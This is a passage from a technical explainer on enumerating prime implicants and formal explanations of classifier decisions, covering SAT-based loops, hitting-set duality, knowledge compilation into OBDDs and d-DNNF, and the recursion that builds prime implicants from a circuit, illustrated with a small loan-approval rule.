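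The algorithm that uses minimal models doesn't need to shrink the prime implicants it finds, but to confirm each one, the solver has to prove that no counterexample exists. The algorithm that uses maximal models gets the answer for each term quickly, but it then has to shrink the term whichever answer it gets.

Both algorithms need one round for each prime implicant, one for each prime implicate in the cover, and one to stop. The cover can be much larger than the list the user wants. For example, the function (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₃₀ ∧ y₃₀) has only 30 prime implicants, but each of its prime implicates contains one variable from every pair, so there are 2³⁰ of them. No CNF over the inputs can omit any of them, so the algorithms need more than a billion rounds to establish that a list of 30 terms is complete. Quine's consensus method would stop at once on this formula, because no variable appears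 in one term and negated in another.

Primer, the program by Previti and colleagues, has to produce prime implicants one at a time. Even at a thousand per second, a billion of them would take more than 11 days. The symbolic methods that Liem and Dubslaff build on can instead represent the whole set in a decision diagram without listing each prime implicant, although the diagram can become too large to fit in memory.

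Some AllSAT programs also use a second solver to test terms against the negated formula. *Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration* (2025) describes several of these programs and reports that none was efficient enough to compete with the leading AllSAT solvers, which use a weaker test.

### Building the cover first

The dual-rail encoding doubles the number of variables, and the search for a minimal or maximal model restricts how the solver may guess. *CoAPI* (Luo, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reduces both problems by splitting the work into two phases. The first phase builds a cover without using the dual rail or minimal models. The second phase encodes the cover with the dual rail and lists the minimal models of the encoding, as in the loan example above.

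The first phase is the simple loop applied to ¬f. It finds an input that gets a "no", extracts an unsatisfiable core to identify which of the input's values cause the "no", and adds a clause that blocks that combination of values. The loop can miss some reasons for a "no", but this is fine because the second phase needs only a CNF equivalent to f. The paper's example is the loan rule with different letters. The solver returns a refused input such as 010, the core is ¬x¬z, and the clause is x ∨ z. The next refused input gives the clause ¬x ∨ y, which completes the cover.

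The clauses in the cover don't have to be prime either. Primer shrinks each clause fully, while CoAPI accepts a core after a few extra solver calls that present the literals in different orders. For listing prime implicants, CoAPI's covers were on average 1.75 times as large as covers of prime clauses. Some effort at this step is still worthwhile, because an older method that reorders the literals at random produced covers thousands of times larger than those of prime clauses and solved only 302 of the 743 test formulas.

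Luo and colleagues took these 743 formulas from benchmarks that Previti and colleagues had introduced, and compared CoAPI with two versions of primer. Each program had one hour per formula. The table shows how many formulas each one solved:

| Program | All prime implicants | All prime implicates |
|---|---|---|
| primer, version a | 722 | 664 |
| primer, version b | 721 | 665 |
| CoAPI with fully shrunk clauses | 722 | 675 |
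| CoAPI with partly shrunk clauses | 732 | 679 |

CoAPI's advantage on prime implicants comes from one family of formulas, QG6, where it solved 81 of 83 and neither version of primer solved more than 66. On the 600 formulas about Geffe generators, which are components of stream ciphers, CoAPI solved 591 and each version of primer solved 596. CoAPI was also slower on the two smallest families, where the cover consists of separate two-literal clauses that primer finds easily. Its advantage was larger for prime implicates, where it was at least ten times as fast as primer in about a quarter of the cases. None of the 743 formulas is a learned classifier, so these results are weak evidence of how either program would perform on one.

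### All the reasons for one decision

Listing the sufficient reasons for a single input is simpler. A reason can only use values that the input has, so half of the dual-rail variables are always false and one variable per feature is enough. For the applicant x = y = z = 1, the remaining variables are x⁺, y⁺ and z⁺, and each is true if the candidate reason includes that feature's value.

A *contrastive explanation* takes the place of the prime implicate. It is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while the others keep their values. This applicant has two. One is {y}, because losing the high income is enough for a refusal. The other is {x, z}, because losing both the job and the guarantor leads to a refusal, but losing only one of them does not. One can also read them off the prime implicates by deleting the literals that are false for the applicant, which turns ¬x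 ∨ y into {y} and x ∨ z into {x, z}. The third prime implicate gives {y, z}, which is not minimal because it contains {y}.

The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. If a candidate reason shares no feature with a contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and changing them can change the decision. For the applicant, a hitting set must contain y and either x or z, so the sufficient reasons are {x, y} and {y, z}.

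Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, use this relation in a loop modelled on MARCO, an algorithm that lists minimal contradictory subsets of constraints. A SAT solver proposes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, and the program tests whether it guarantees the decision. If it does, the program prints it and blocks every set that contains it. If not, the program shrinks the set of free features to a new contrastive explanation. For the loan applicant, the loop runs as follows:

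| Round | Features kept | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | yes | contrastive explanation {y} |
| 2 | y | yes | contrastive explanation {x, z} |
| 3 | x, y | no | sufficient reason {x, y} |
| 4 | y, z | no | sufficient reason {y, z} |
| 5 | no candidate left | | stop |

In round 2, changing x and z gives applicant 010, whom the bank refuses. Neither change is enough alone, since the bank approves both 011 and 110, so the set {x, z} is minimal.

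The roles can also be swapped, so that the solver proposes sets of features to change. If changing a proposed set cannot alter the decision, the program shrinks the set of remaining features to a sufficient reason. This loop finds the same two lists, but it yields a sufficient reason in its first round. The solver first proposes changing nothing, which leaves the decision as it is, so the program shrinks the full input.

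Cuartas Granada and colleagues compared both directions on finite automata, which read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. An explanation is a set of positions in the string, and they test each candidate with a check on automata instead of a SAT call. They also tried a warm start, which first changes each position alone and records those that can flip the decision. On average, a decision had 50 sufficient reasons and 255 contrastive explanations. Among the runs that finished within 600 seconds, proposing changes took 23.97 seconds on average, proposing reasons took 21.59, and proposing reasons after a warm start took 19.36. These averages exclude the hardest inputs, on which proposing changes worked better. The warm start made a very large difference on the largest automaton, which had 30,590 states and combined 98 patterns for detecting malicious network traffic.

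For some models, all the contrastive explanations can be found before the search begins. In a decision tree, each path to the opposite answer gives a set of features on which the input conflicts with that path, as in the search for the smallest change. Removing every set that contains another leaves all the contrastive explanations. General tools can then list their minimal hitting sets.

Kabir and Meel (2025), in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets*, compared six such tools. Their own, MinHit-ASP, uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solutions are minimal by definition. Each set in the family becomes one rule, so the loan applicant needs only the rules "y" and "x or z". With 1,000 seconds per instance, the tools solved these numbers of about 3,000 instances:

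| Tool | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| MinHit-ASP | 1,948 |
| Hitman | 1,846 |
| Repeated calls to a SAT solver | 1,735 |
| MtMiner | 1,002 |
| Repeated calls to an integer programming solver | 647 |
| SHD | 633 |

Repeated SAT calls are the simplest approach and did nearly as well as the specialised tools, so they are a reasonable first choice. All the tools had trouble with very large families. Of the 69 instances with between one and ten million sets, MtMiner solved the most, 14, and MinHit-ASP solved 9. A tree with millions of leaves could produce families of that size, although most trained trees are much smaller.

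### The shortest reason first

The same loop finds a shortest sufficient reason if the program computes a *smallest* hitting set each time instead of a minimal one. A minimal hitting set is one from which no element can be dropped, while a smallest one has the fewest elements possible. The first candidate that guarantees the decision is then a shortest sufficient reason, because every sufficient reason hits all the contrastive explanations, including those found so far, and so has at least as many elements as the candidate.

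Suppose that an input has four features, a, b, c and d, and that its sufficient reasons are {a, b} and {a, c, d}. The loop could run like this:

1. Keeping nothing fails, and the program finds the contrastive explanation {a}.
2. Keeping a fails, and the program finds {b, c}.
3. The smallest hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. If the solver proposes {a, c}, the test fails, and the program finds {b, d}.
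4. The only smallest hitting set is now {a, b}, which passes the test.

At step 4, {a, c, d} is also a minimal hitting set. A loop that accepts any minimal hitting set could have returned it first, and the deletion loop returns it if it tests b before the other features.

Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, so each round takes more computation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest using an integer programming or MaxSAT solver for this step. The program may also need many rounds, collecting many contrastive explanations before any candidate passes. If a user stops it early, the size of the last candidate is still a lower bound on the length of every reason. For example, if the last failed candidate had seven features, every reason has at least seven.

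The swapped loop finds a smallest change in the same way. For the loan applicant, its first successful proposal is {y}, losing the high income.

Finding a shortest prime implicant of a whole function requires the dual-rail variables again. In 1997, Manquinho, Flores and colleagues, in *Prime Implicant Computation Using Satisfiability Algorithms*, wrote the problem for CNF formulas as an integer program that minimizes the number of true variables subject to the dual-rail clauses. One of their two algorithms solves it as a sequence of satisfiability problems. It starts by allowing at most n true variables, where n is the number of inputs, and after each solution lowers the limit to one less than that solution's size. For the loan rule, the first solution might be xyz. With a limit of two, the solver finds xy, and with a limit of one it finds nothing, so the shortest prime implicants have two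 literals.

The other program searches for solutions in one pass and abandons any branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far. Manquinho and colleagues concluded that general integer programming solvers may be unsuitable for this problem. On one formula whose smallest prime implicant has 94 literals, the commercial solver CPLEX took 2,529 seconds, while a SAT-based program took less than one second. These are 1997 versions, and integer programming solvers have improved a great deal since.

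The linear search can also list prime implicants in order of length by keeping the limit at its lowest satisfiable value until no solutions of that length remain, then raising it. For models without a CNF over the inputs, the minimal-model algorithm of Previti and colleagues lists them in the same order if it takes a smallest model of H in each round.

### Blocking clauses and stopping early

A solver learns clauses as it searches and regularly deletes those that no longer help. As Toda and Soh point out, it must never delete a blocking clause, because the same solution could then return. Each prime implicant printed therefore makes the formula permanently longer. The majority vote of 21 features has 352,716 prime implicants, and each needs a blocking clause of 11 literals, which adds almost 3.9 million literals in total. The cover adds another 352,716 clauses of the same length, because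 if at least 11 of the 21 features are true, any 11 features must include a true one.

The solver must consider the blocking clauses whenever it deduces values, the step where modern solvers spend most of their time, so the loop tends to slow down as more are added. Toda and Soh consider blocking clauses a good choice if there are few solutions or if even one is hard to find. Blocking clauses also require little or no change to the solver.

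Some solvers list solutions without blocking clauses. After each solution, such a solver goes back to its last guess and tries the opposite value, so it never visits the same assignment twice and its formula doesn't grow with the number of solutions. This works with the 2014 encoding, whose models are all prime implicants, but not with the plain dual-rail encoding, because most of its models are implicants that are not prime. Even with the 2014 encoding, the solver still has to visit the prime implicants one by one.

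The list can be too long to finish, but every term printed before the program stops is a correct prime implicant. There is no guarantee about the remaining terms, including how many there are. A partial list can therefore give wrong values for *formal feature attribution*, the share of all sufficient reasons that contain a given feature, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues compute from the complete list. For the loan applicant, the shares are 1 for the income and 0.5 each for the job and the guarantor. If the loop stops after printing {x, y}, the guarantor appears to have a share of 0 instead of 0.5.

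Some conclusions hold even if the program stops early. As with the parallel checks, a feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every sufficient reason. Any feature in a contrastive explanation the program has found must also appear in some sufficient reason, even if the program has not printed that reason yet. In the loan example, the program finds {x, z} in round 2, which shows that the guarantor appears in some sufficient reason. Showing that a feature appears in no sufficient reason usually requires the whole list.

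The direction of the loop determines how soon the first results appear. With minimal candidates on the majority vote, the program can't print a prime implicant until it has found enough prime implicates to force candidates to have 11 literals. With maximal candidates, it shrinks the first "yes" input to a prime implicant immediately. Maximal candidates, or the swapped loop for a single input, are therefore better for finding a few reasons quickly, but finding the shortest reason requires starting from the smallest candidates and waiting longer for the first result.

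## Compiling a formula into a tractable circuit

The SAT-based methods run a new search for every term they test. The solver keeps the clauses it has learned, but the next search may still be long. *Compilation* does the hard work once, at the start, by translating the formula into a circuit with a restricted structure. Each later test is then a single pass over that circuit.

Suppose that compiling a model takes an hour and that a SAT solver needs one second per explanation. If tests on the circuit take almost no time, compilation saves time overall after 3,600 explanations. With 50 features and a circuit of 100,000 edges, the deletion loop makes 50 passes over the circuit, or about five million steps, which takes a fraction of a second. However, the circuit may be too large to build.

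### What each restriction makes easy

The circuits in question consist of AND nodes, OR nodes and literals, and several nodes may share the same part. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen kinds by how small they can be and by which questions about them take polynomial time. Four restrictions matter for prime implicants:

- *Decomposable*: the branches of an AND node share no variables. If each branch can be true by itself, they can all be true together, so one pass from the leaves upward shows whether any input satisfies the circuit. Without the restriction this fails, as x ∧ ¬x shows.
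- *Deterministic*: no input makes two branches of the same OR node true. In a circuit that is also decomposable, one pass then counts the satisfying inputs, by adding the counts at OR nodes and multiplying them at AND nodes.
- *Decision*: every OR node has the form (v ∧ A) ∨ (¬v ∧ B), which amounts to a test on the variable v with two outgoing edges. Such a node is always deterministic. A program can recognise one at sight, whereas checking whether an arbitrary OR node is deterministic is coNP-complete.
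- *Ordered*: every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some.

Combining these restrictions gives the main circuit languages. NNF stands for negation normal form, which means that negation appears only on variables.

| Language | Restrictions | Questions that take polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | decomposable | Does any input satisfy the circuit? |
| d-DNNF | decomposable and deterministic | also: How many inputs do? Is this term an implicant? |
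| decision-DNNF | decomposable, and every OR node is a decision node | the same as for d-DNNF |
| FBDD (free binary decision diagram) | only decision nodes, and no path tests a variable twice | the same as for d-DNNF |
| OBDD | an FBDD with one fixed order | also: Are two diagrams equivalent? |

From most to least compact, the languages are DNNF, d-DNNF, decision-DNNF, FBDD and OBDD. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) collects the proofs that some functions have a DNNF exponentially smaller than any d-DNNF, and that others have a d-DNNF exponentially smaller than any decision-DNNF. The gap between decision-DNNF and FBDD is smaller. Converting a decision-DNNF with n nodes into an FBDD can produce a size of roughly n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Darwiche and Marquis advise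 listing the operations an application needs and then choosing the most compact language that supports them. Plain DNNF doesn't support efficient implicant tests, and an OBDD is only necessary if the user also wants to combine or compare functions.

In a decision-DNNF, the implicant test is simple. Call a node *forced* if it is true for every input that fits the term. Three rules, applied from the leaves upward, decide whether the top node is forced:

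1. A literal is forced if the term contains it.
2. An AND node is forced if all its branches are.
3. If the term fixes the variable of a decision node, the node is forced when the selected branch is. Otherwise both branches must be forced.

The loan rule needs a single decision node on x, with the literal y on the "true" branch and z on the "false" branch. The term yz is an implicant because it makes both branches true, so the node is true whatever the value of x. The term y is not an implicant because the node is still false when x and z are both false.

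For a general d-DNNF, the test has to fix the term's literals, count the settings of the m remaining variables that satisfy the circuit, and check whether the count is 2ᵐ. The term yz leaves one variable free and its count is 1 + 1 = 2, so it passes. The program should use exact integers, because floating-point rounding can make the test accept a term that is not an implicant. For example, if a term leaves 60 variables free and only one of the matching inputs fails to satisfy the circuit, the satisfying fraction is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which a 64-bit floating-point number rounds to 1.

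The same circuit can test reasons for a "no". A term forces a "no" exactly when no input consistent with it satisfies the circuit, which decomposability makes easy to check. Listing all the reasons for a "no" may still require a circuit for ¬f. Swapping the "yes" and "no" end nodes of an OBDD for f gives an OBDD for ¬f. For d-DNNF, Darwiche and Marquis left open whether negation is always possible without a large increase in size, so ¬f is usually compiled separately.

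### Building an OBDD with Apply

The classic way to build an OBDD is bottom-up. A program makes a small diagram for each clause and joins the diagrams one after another with an operation called *Apply*. Apply takes two OBDDs with the same variable order, and an operator such as AND:

1. If one diagram is just "yes" or "no", the result follows at once. For AND, "yes" returns the other diagram and "no" returns "no".
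2. Otherwise, find which variable comes earlier in the order among those tested at the two roots. Split each diagram that tests it at its root, and leave the other diagram as it is.
3. Call Apply on the two "true" parts and on the two "false" parts, and join the results with a new node for that variable.
4. Store the result for this pair of nodes, in case the same pair comes up again.

With the variable order x, y, z, the diagrams for the loan example's clauses (¬x ∨ y) and (x ∨ z) both test x first. When x = 1, the clauses reduce to y and "yes", so their conjunction is y. When x = 0, they reduce to "yes" and z, so their conjunction is z. The combined diagram has three decision nodes, one for each variable.

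The order y, z, x takes more steps:

| Pair | Variable | Result if true | Result if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬x ∨ y and x ∨ z | y | x ∨ z | next pair |
| ¬x and x ∨ z | z | ¬x | next pair |
| ¬x and x | x | no | no |

Both branches of the last pair lead to "no", so the program deletes that node. The final diagram has five decision nodes: one for y, two for z and two for x.

An OBDD can be simplified in two ways, by deleting a node whose two edges lead to the same place and by merging nodes that test the same variable and have the same successors. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that the simplified diagram is the unique smallest one for a given variable order. The program can therefore shrink the diagram after every step, and two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams are identical.

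Step 4 limits the work to one call per pair of nodes, so joining two diagrams with 1,000 nodes each takes at most about a million calls. For 20 such diagrams, the limit rises to 1,000²⁰ calls. Darwiche and Marquis show that joining an arbitrary number of OBDDs cannot be guaranteed to take polynomial time, even if they all use the same variable order.

Apply does not strictly need a fixed feature order. For random forests, Ji and Darwiche use a version that lets paths test features in different orders and test the same feature more than once. It records which values of each feature are still possible on the current path and leaves out branches for values already ruled out. They know of no useful bound on its running time.

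### How much the variable order matters

The loan rule has six possible variable orders. Its OBDD has three decision nodes if x comes first, four if x is in the middle and five if x is last. Once x is known, only one other feature matters. If the diagram tests y and z first, it has to keep track of both until it reaches x.

The general rule is that an OBDD needs a separate node for every different function that can remain after the earlier variables have received values. Razgon (2013), in *On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth*, uses this to prove lower bounds on size. A standard example is the formula

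(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (x₂₀ ∨ y₂₀)

With the variable order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the diagram handles one clause at a time and has 40 decision nodes. If all the x variables come before all the y variables, the diagram has to distinguish every possible set of unsatisfied clauses among the 20. There are 2²⁰ such sets, and the diagram has 2,097,150 decision nodes.

A reasonable first variable order for an OBDD places variables that occur in the same clauses close together. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so OBDD programs usually start from a heuristic order and reorder the variables while they build the diagram.

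### Recording the search of a SAT solver

The second way to build a circuit is top-down. An ordinary SAT solver stops at the first satisfying assignment. If it instead explores both values of every variable it branches on, the record of its search is a circuit. Huang and Darwiche, in *The Language of Search*, show that different versions of the search produce different languages, including FBDD, OBDD and a subset of d-DNNF. The version that produces decision-DNNF works as follows:

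1. If no clauses remain, return "true". If some clause has no literals left, return "false".
2. If a clause has one literal left, fix that literal and simplify.
3. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, compile each group by itself and join the results with an AND node.
4. Otherwise choose a variable, compile the formulas for both of its values, and join them with a decision node.
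5. Store the circuit for each group, and reuse it if the same group comes up again.

In the loan rule, (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z), the two clauses share x, so the program cannot compile them separately. If it branches on x first, x = 1 satisfies the second clause and reduces the first to y, while x = 0 satisfies the first and reduces the second to z. This gives the circuit with one decision node used above. Branching on y first gives a larger circuit, because y = 1 leaves the clause x ∨ z, which needs another decision node on x. For y = 0, ¬x and z both follow without another decision.

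The loan rule is too small for splitting and storing to help. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, use an example where both do:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ a) ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ b)

Setting a = 1 forces ¬b and leaves the clause c ∨ d. The clause shares no variable with ¬b, so the program compiles it separately, as a decision on c. Setting a = 0 forces b and leaves the same clause, so the program reuses the stored circuit. The clause has three satisfying settings, and each value of a allows one value of b, so there are 3 + 3 = 6 satisfying inputs.

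Splitting also distinguishes this method from OBDDs. The 20 clauses (xᵢ ∨ yᵢ) share no variables, so the program splits them into 20 independent groups before it branches on any variable. The circuit has 20 decision nodes under any variable order.

According to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026), the compilers C2D, Dsharp, D4 and SharpSAT-TD all produce decision-DNNF rather than general d-DNNF. They differ mainly in how they choose variables. Lagniez and Marquis introduced D4 in *An Improved Decision-DNNF Compiler*. It occasionally runs a graph-partitioning program to find variables whose removal breaks the formula into independent parts. In many of their experiments, D4 was significantly faster than C2D and Dsharp and produced smaller circuits.

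Xu and colleagues spread the work over many machines. Their program, dkc, divides the formula into cases by fixing a few variables in different ways and sends each case to a worker that runs D4. Each worker keeps its part of the circuit in its own memory. On formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 900 seconds and 32 GiB of memory, the number of formulas compiled rose with the number of workers:

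| Program | Formulas compiled |
|---|---|
| D4 on its own | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc compiled about 50% more formulas than one copy of D4. On some formulas it was slower than D4, probably because splitting the formula into cases disrupted the choices that lead D4 to a compact circuit. Queries on the finished circuit were also often slower, because sending messages between machines took longer than the passes over the circuit. An explanation takes one query per feature, so these delays add up, and it is better to keep a circuit on one machine if it fits.

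Other recent compilers avoid some of the loss from translating a model into CNF. *Circuit-Aware D-DNNF Compilation* describes one that also reads the original circuit and drops variables whose values no longer matter. It compiled more formulas and produced smaller circuits than the version without this step. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) describes one that starts from weighted counting constraints, the form that binarized networks and voting rules take.

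*d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compared both ways of building circuits and found that many more formulas compiled to d-DNNF than to OBDDs, and in much less time. The formulas combined Boolean logic with other theories such as arithmetic and were not classifiers, but the explanation is general. An OBDD must follow one variable order and has only one minimal form for that order, so the compiler has less freedom to find a small circuit.

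### Bounds on the size

The size of a circuit compiled from a CNF depends on how closely the clauses connect the variables. Treewidth and pathwidth measure this on a graph with a point for every variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same clause. The graph is covered with groups of variables arranged in a tree, so that every line lies within some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected. The *treewidth* is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. The *pathwidth* is the same measure when the groups have to form a single row. For the loan rule, the groups {x, y} and {x, z} are enough, so both widths are 1.

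A row of groups suggests an order for an OBDD. After the diagram has passed some of the groups, the earlier variables affect the remaining clauses only through the variables in the current group. The number of different remaining functions is therefore on the order of 2ᵖ for pathwidth p. Razgon gives the following bounds for a CNF with n variables:

| Width of the CNF | OBDD | DNNF |
|---|---|---|
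| pathwidth p | O(2ᵖ n) | O(2ᵖ n) |
| treewidth k | O(nᵏ) | O(2ᵏ n) |

Razgon confirms the difference in the second row by constructing, for every fixed k, CNFs of treewidth at most k whose OBDDs have size at least proportional to n^(k/4) in every variable order. Decision-DNNFs also stay small at low treewidth. Capelli and colleagues propose a diagram that follows a tree of variables instead of a single order. It keeps the Apply operation and unique minimal form of OBDDs but stays small at low treewidth.

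Long clauses can make a CNF's widths misleadingly high. A clause with 50 literals connects all 50 of its variables, which gives a treewidth of 49, although an OBDD with 50 nodes can represent the clause. Razgon therefore extends the OBDD bounds to a graph that has vertices for clauses as well as variables, where this single clause has width 1. According to *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (2025), nobody knows whether decision-DNNFs always stay small when the width of this second graph is low.

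A single counting constraint compiles into an OBDD of manageable size. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) lists how many nodes per variable an OBDD needs for several kinds of constraint. For "at least k of n", the number is proportional to the smaller of k and n − k. For a weighted sum with whole-number weights, it is at most 2W + 1, where W is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A linear model therefore has a small OBDD if its weights are small whole numbers, but W can be very large if the weights are rounded to six digits.

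Some functions have no small OBDD in any variable order. The best-known example in this literature is the *hidden weighted bit* function, which counts the true inputs among its n inputs and outputs the k-th input if the count is k, or 0 if no input is true. Amarilli and colleagues cite Bryant's proof that its OBDDs have exponential size, but it has a small d-DNNF. For each k from 1 to n, one can build an OBDD that checks whether exactly k inputs are true and the k-th is one of them, using at most k + 1 nodes per variable. An OR node joins these n OBDDs, and it is deterministic because each assignment has only one count. For 30 variables, 14,850 decision nodes are enough.

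Other functions are hard for all the languages in the table. Amarilli and colleagues prove that if a CNF has short clauses, no negated variables and few occurrences of each variable, even its smallest DNNF is exponential in the treewidth. In some such CNFs, the treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables. A better language would probably not remove the problem entirely. Darwiche and Marquis note that if some language could represent every formula in polynomial size and allow a polynomial-time check of whether the formula implies a given clause, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

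### Removing the auxiliary variables

If the CNF contains auxiliary variables, so does the compiled circuit, and its prime implicants are those of the encoding rather than the model. The auxiliary variables must therefore be removed. In a decomposable circuit, this only requires replacing each of their literals with "true". The result is a correct DNNF for the model, but it may not be deterministic, and without determinism the implicant test is no longer easy. In general, removing many variables from a d-DNNF while keeping it deterministic is intractable.

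Auxiliary variables that the inputs fully determine are an exception, because removing them cannot make two branches of an OR node true for the same input. If it did, each branch would have a different setting of the auxiliary variables. The encoding would then have two satisfying assignments for that input, which is impossible when the definitions are complete.

Complete definitions are essential here. SAT users often keep only one direction of each definition, for example a → (x ∧ y) instead of a ↔ (x ∧ y), because it saves clauses and does not affect satisfiability. Take a bank that approves applicants with a job and a high income, or with a guarantor and collateral (w):

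(x ∧ y) ∨ (z ∧ w)

Let a stand for x ∧ y and b for z ∧ w. With one-directional definitions, an applicant who has all four features satisfies the encoding in three ways, because a, b or both can be true. The count for the term xy is 6 instead of 4, so the implicant test gives a wrong answer.

With complete definitions the counts are right, but the circuit may no longer be a decision-DNNF. If the compiler branches on a first, the case a = 1 fixes x and y and leaves the definition of b. The case a = 0 fixes b, z and w and leaves ¬x ∨ ¬y. Replacing the auxiliary literals by "true" gives

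(x ∧ y ∧ R) ∨ (z ∧ w ∧ (¬x ∨ (x ∧ ¬y)))

where R is what remains of the definition of b and is always true. The decision on a has become a plain OR node. It is still deterministic, because x ∧ y holds on the left and fails on the right, but no single variable separates the two sides.

A program that ignores the change and looks for a forced branch would wrongly reject the term zw. The term guarantees approval, but it forces neither side of the OR node, because the left side also needs x and y, and the right side fails if both are true. Counting correctly accepts the term. Of the four settings of x and y, one satisfies the left side and three satisfy the right, which adds up to 4 = 2². Algorithms that build prime implicants from the two branches of a decision node face the same difficulty. It also arises at the node that joins the parts of a circuit from dkc, and in d-DNNFs translated from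 some other languages.

Letting the compiler branch only on input variables preserves the decision nodes. The compiler then deduces the values of the auxiliary variables, and removing these variables leaves no plain OR nodes. This restriction can make the circuit much larger, because some functions with a small d-DNNF have only exponentially large decision-DNNFs.

The part R is unnecessary, but simplification does not always remove it. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* finds such parts by counting satisfying assignments before removing the auxiliary variables. A part with m input variables and 2ᵐ satisfying assignments is always true once the auxiliary variables are removed, so the program can delete it. Removing both the auxiliary variables and these leftover parts made circuits 77.5% smaller on average. Deleting the leftover parts made circuits 22.2% smaller than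 removing the variables alone.

### When the circuit outgrows the memory

Compilation usually fails by running out of memory. In a bottom-up build, the number of nodes jumps after some calls to Apply and can peak far above the size of the finished diagram. In a top-down build, the store of compiled groups keeps growing, but the program can rarely reuse them. When either happens, waiting longer seldom helps.

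An unfinished OBDD can show that a term is not an implicant of the model, but not that it is one. It represents only the clauses joined so far, so it accepts every input that the model accepts and perhaps others. If a term does not force this weaker function to be true, it cannot be an implicant.

If compiling a CNF to an OBDD fails, the first thing to change is the variable order, then the order in which the program joins the clauses. If neither helps, a decision-DNNF compiler may succeed on the same CNF. Simplifying the CNF beforehand also helps, and dkc spends up to five seconds on this. The simplified formula must be equivalent to the original, at least over the input variables. Some preprocessors preserve only satisfiability or the number of solutions, and a circuit built from their output can have different prime implicants.

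A user who needs explanations for only some inputs can fix a feature before compiling. With x = 1, the loan rule shrinks to y, and the circuit for y is enough to test every term that contains x, but not yz, which leaves x free. If the circuit is still too large after these steps, the user can turn to the SAT-based methods.

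## Computing prime implicants from a compiled circuit

Testing a term on a compiled circuit takes one pass, but testing every term would still take too long. With 21 features there are 3²¹ terms, more than ten billion. Programs that list prime implicants from a circuit therefore build them from the prime implicants of its smaller parts. Coudert and Madre worked out this method for OBDDs in the early 1990s.

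### Splitting on one variable

Choose a variable x. Let f₁ be the function f with x set to true, and f₀ the function with x set to false. A prime implicant of f can leave x out, contain x or contain ¬x:

- **Without x.** Since x can take either value, the term is an implicant of f exactly when it forces both f₁ and f₀ to be true. Removing literals cannot bring x in, so the prime implicants of f without x are exactly the prime implicants of f₀ ∧ f₁.
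- **With x.** The term has the form x ∧ u, and it is an implicant of f exactly when u is an implicant of f₁. It is prime if we can remove neither a literal of u nor x itself. So u must be a prime implicant of f₁, and it must not force f₀, because then u alone would force f.
- **With ¬x.** The same holds with f₁ and f₀ swapped.

For the loan rule, (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z), setting x to true leaves f₁ = y, and setting it to false leaves f₀ = z:

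| Part | Function | Its prime implicants | Do they force the other half? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without x | y ∧ z | yz | no test needed | yz |
| with x | y | y | no, y does not force z | xy |
| with ¬x | z | z | no, z does not force y | ¬xz |

The term yz, which no path of the decision tree contains, comes from the AND of the two halves.

The recursion works for any variable. If we split on y instead, setting y to true leaves x ∨ z, and setting it to false leaves ¬x ∧ z. The AND of these two is ¬x ∧ z, which gives the prime implicant ¬xz. The prime implicants of x ∨ z are x and z. Neither implies ¬x ∧ z, so we add y to each and get xy and yz. The only prime implicant of ¬x ∧ z is ¬xz, which does imply x ∨ z, so the recursion leaves out ¬x¬yz because it is not prime. The result is the same three prime implicants.

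A program can find the terms to drop by set subtraction, without testing each term. Suppose u is a prime implicant of f₁ that also implies f₀. Then u is an implicant of f₀ ∧ f₁, and it is prime there because any shorter part of u that implied f₀ ∧ f₁ would also imply f₁. The terms to drop from the list for f₁ are therefore exactly those that also appear on the list for f₀ ∧ f₁. In the split on y, ¬xz was on both lists.

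### One diagram for the whole set

An OBDD over the features represents a set of inputs. It can't represent a set of terms, because each feature x can appear in a term as x, as ¬x, or not at all. Coudert and Madre therefore use the pairs of occurrence and sign variables mentioned earlier, written oₓ and sₓ here. The sign is true for x and false for ¬x. As Liem and Dubslaff point out, about 1.58 variables per feature would be enough for three options, but using two gives each feature its own pair.

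An OBDD over these new variables represents a set of terms, and the recursion becomes a formula on diagrams. If P₁, P₀ and P are the diagrams for the prime implicants of f₁, f₀ and f₀ ∧ f₁, the diagram for f is

(¬oₓ ∧ P) ∨ (oₓ ∧ sₓ ∧ P₁ ∧ ¬P) ∨ (oₓ ∧ ¬sₓ ∧ P₀ ∧ ¬P)

The recursion stops at constant functions. If f is always true, its only prime implicant is the empty term, so all the occurrence variables are false. If f is always false, it has no prime implicants.

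The terms in P₁ and P₀ don't contain x, so their diagrams already require oₓ to be false. A program has to remove this condition before it adds the literal on x. Otherwise it combines "oₓ is false" with "oₓ is true", and every term that contains a literal disappears.

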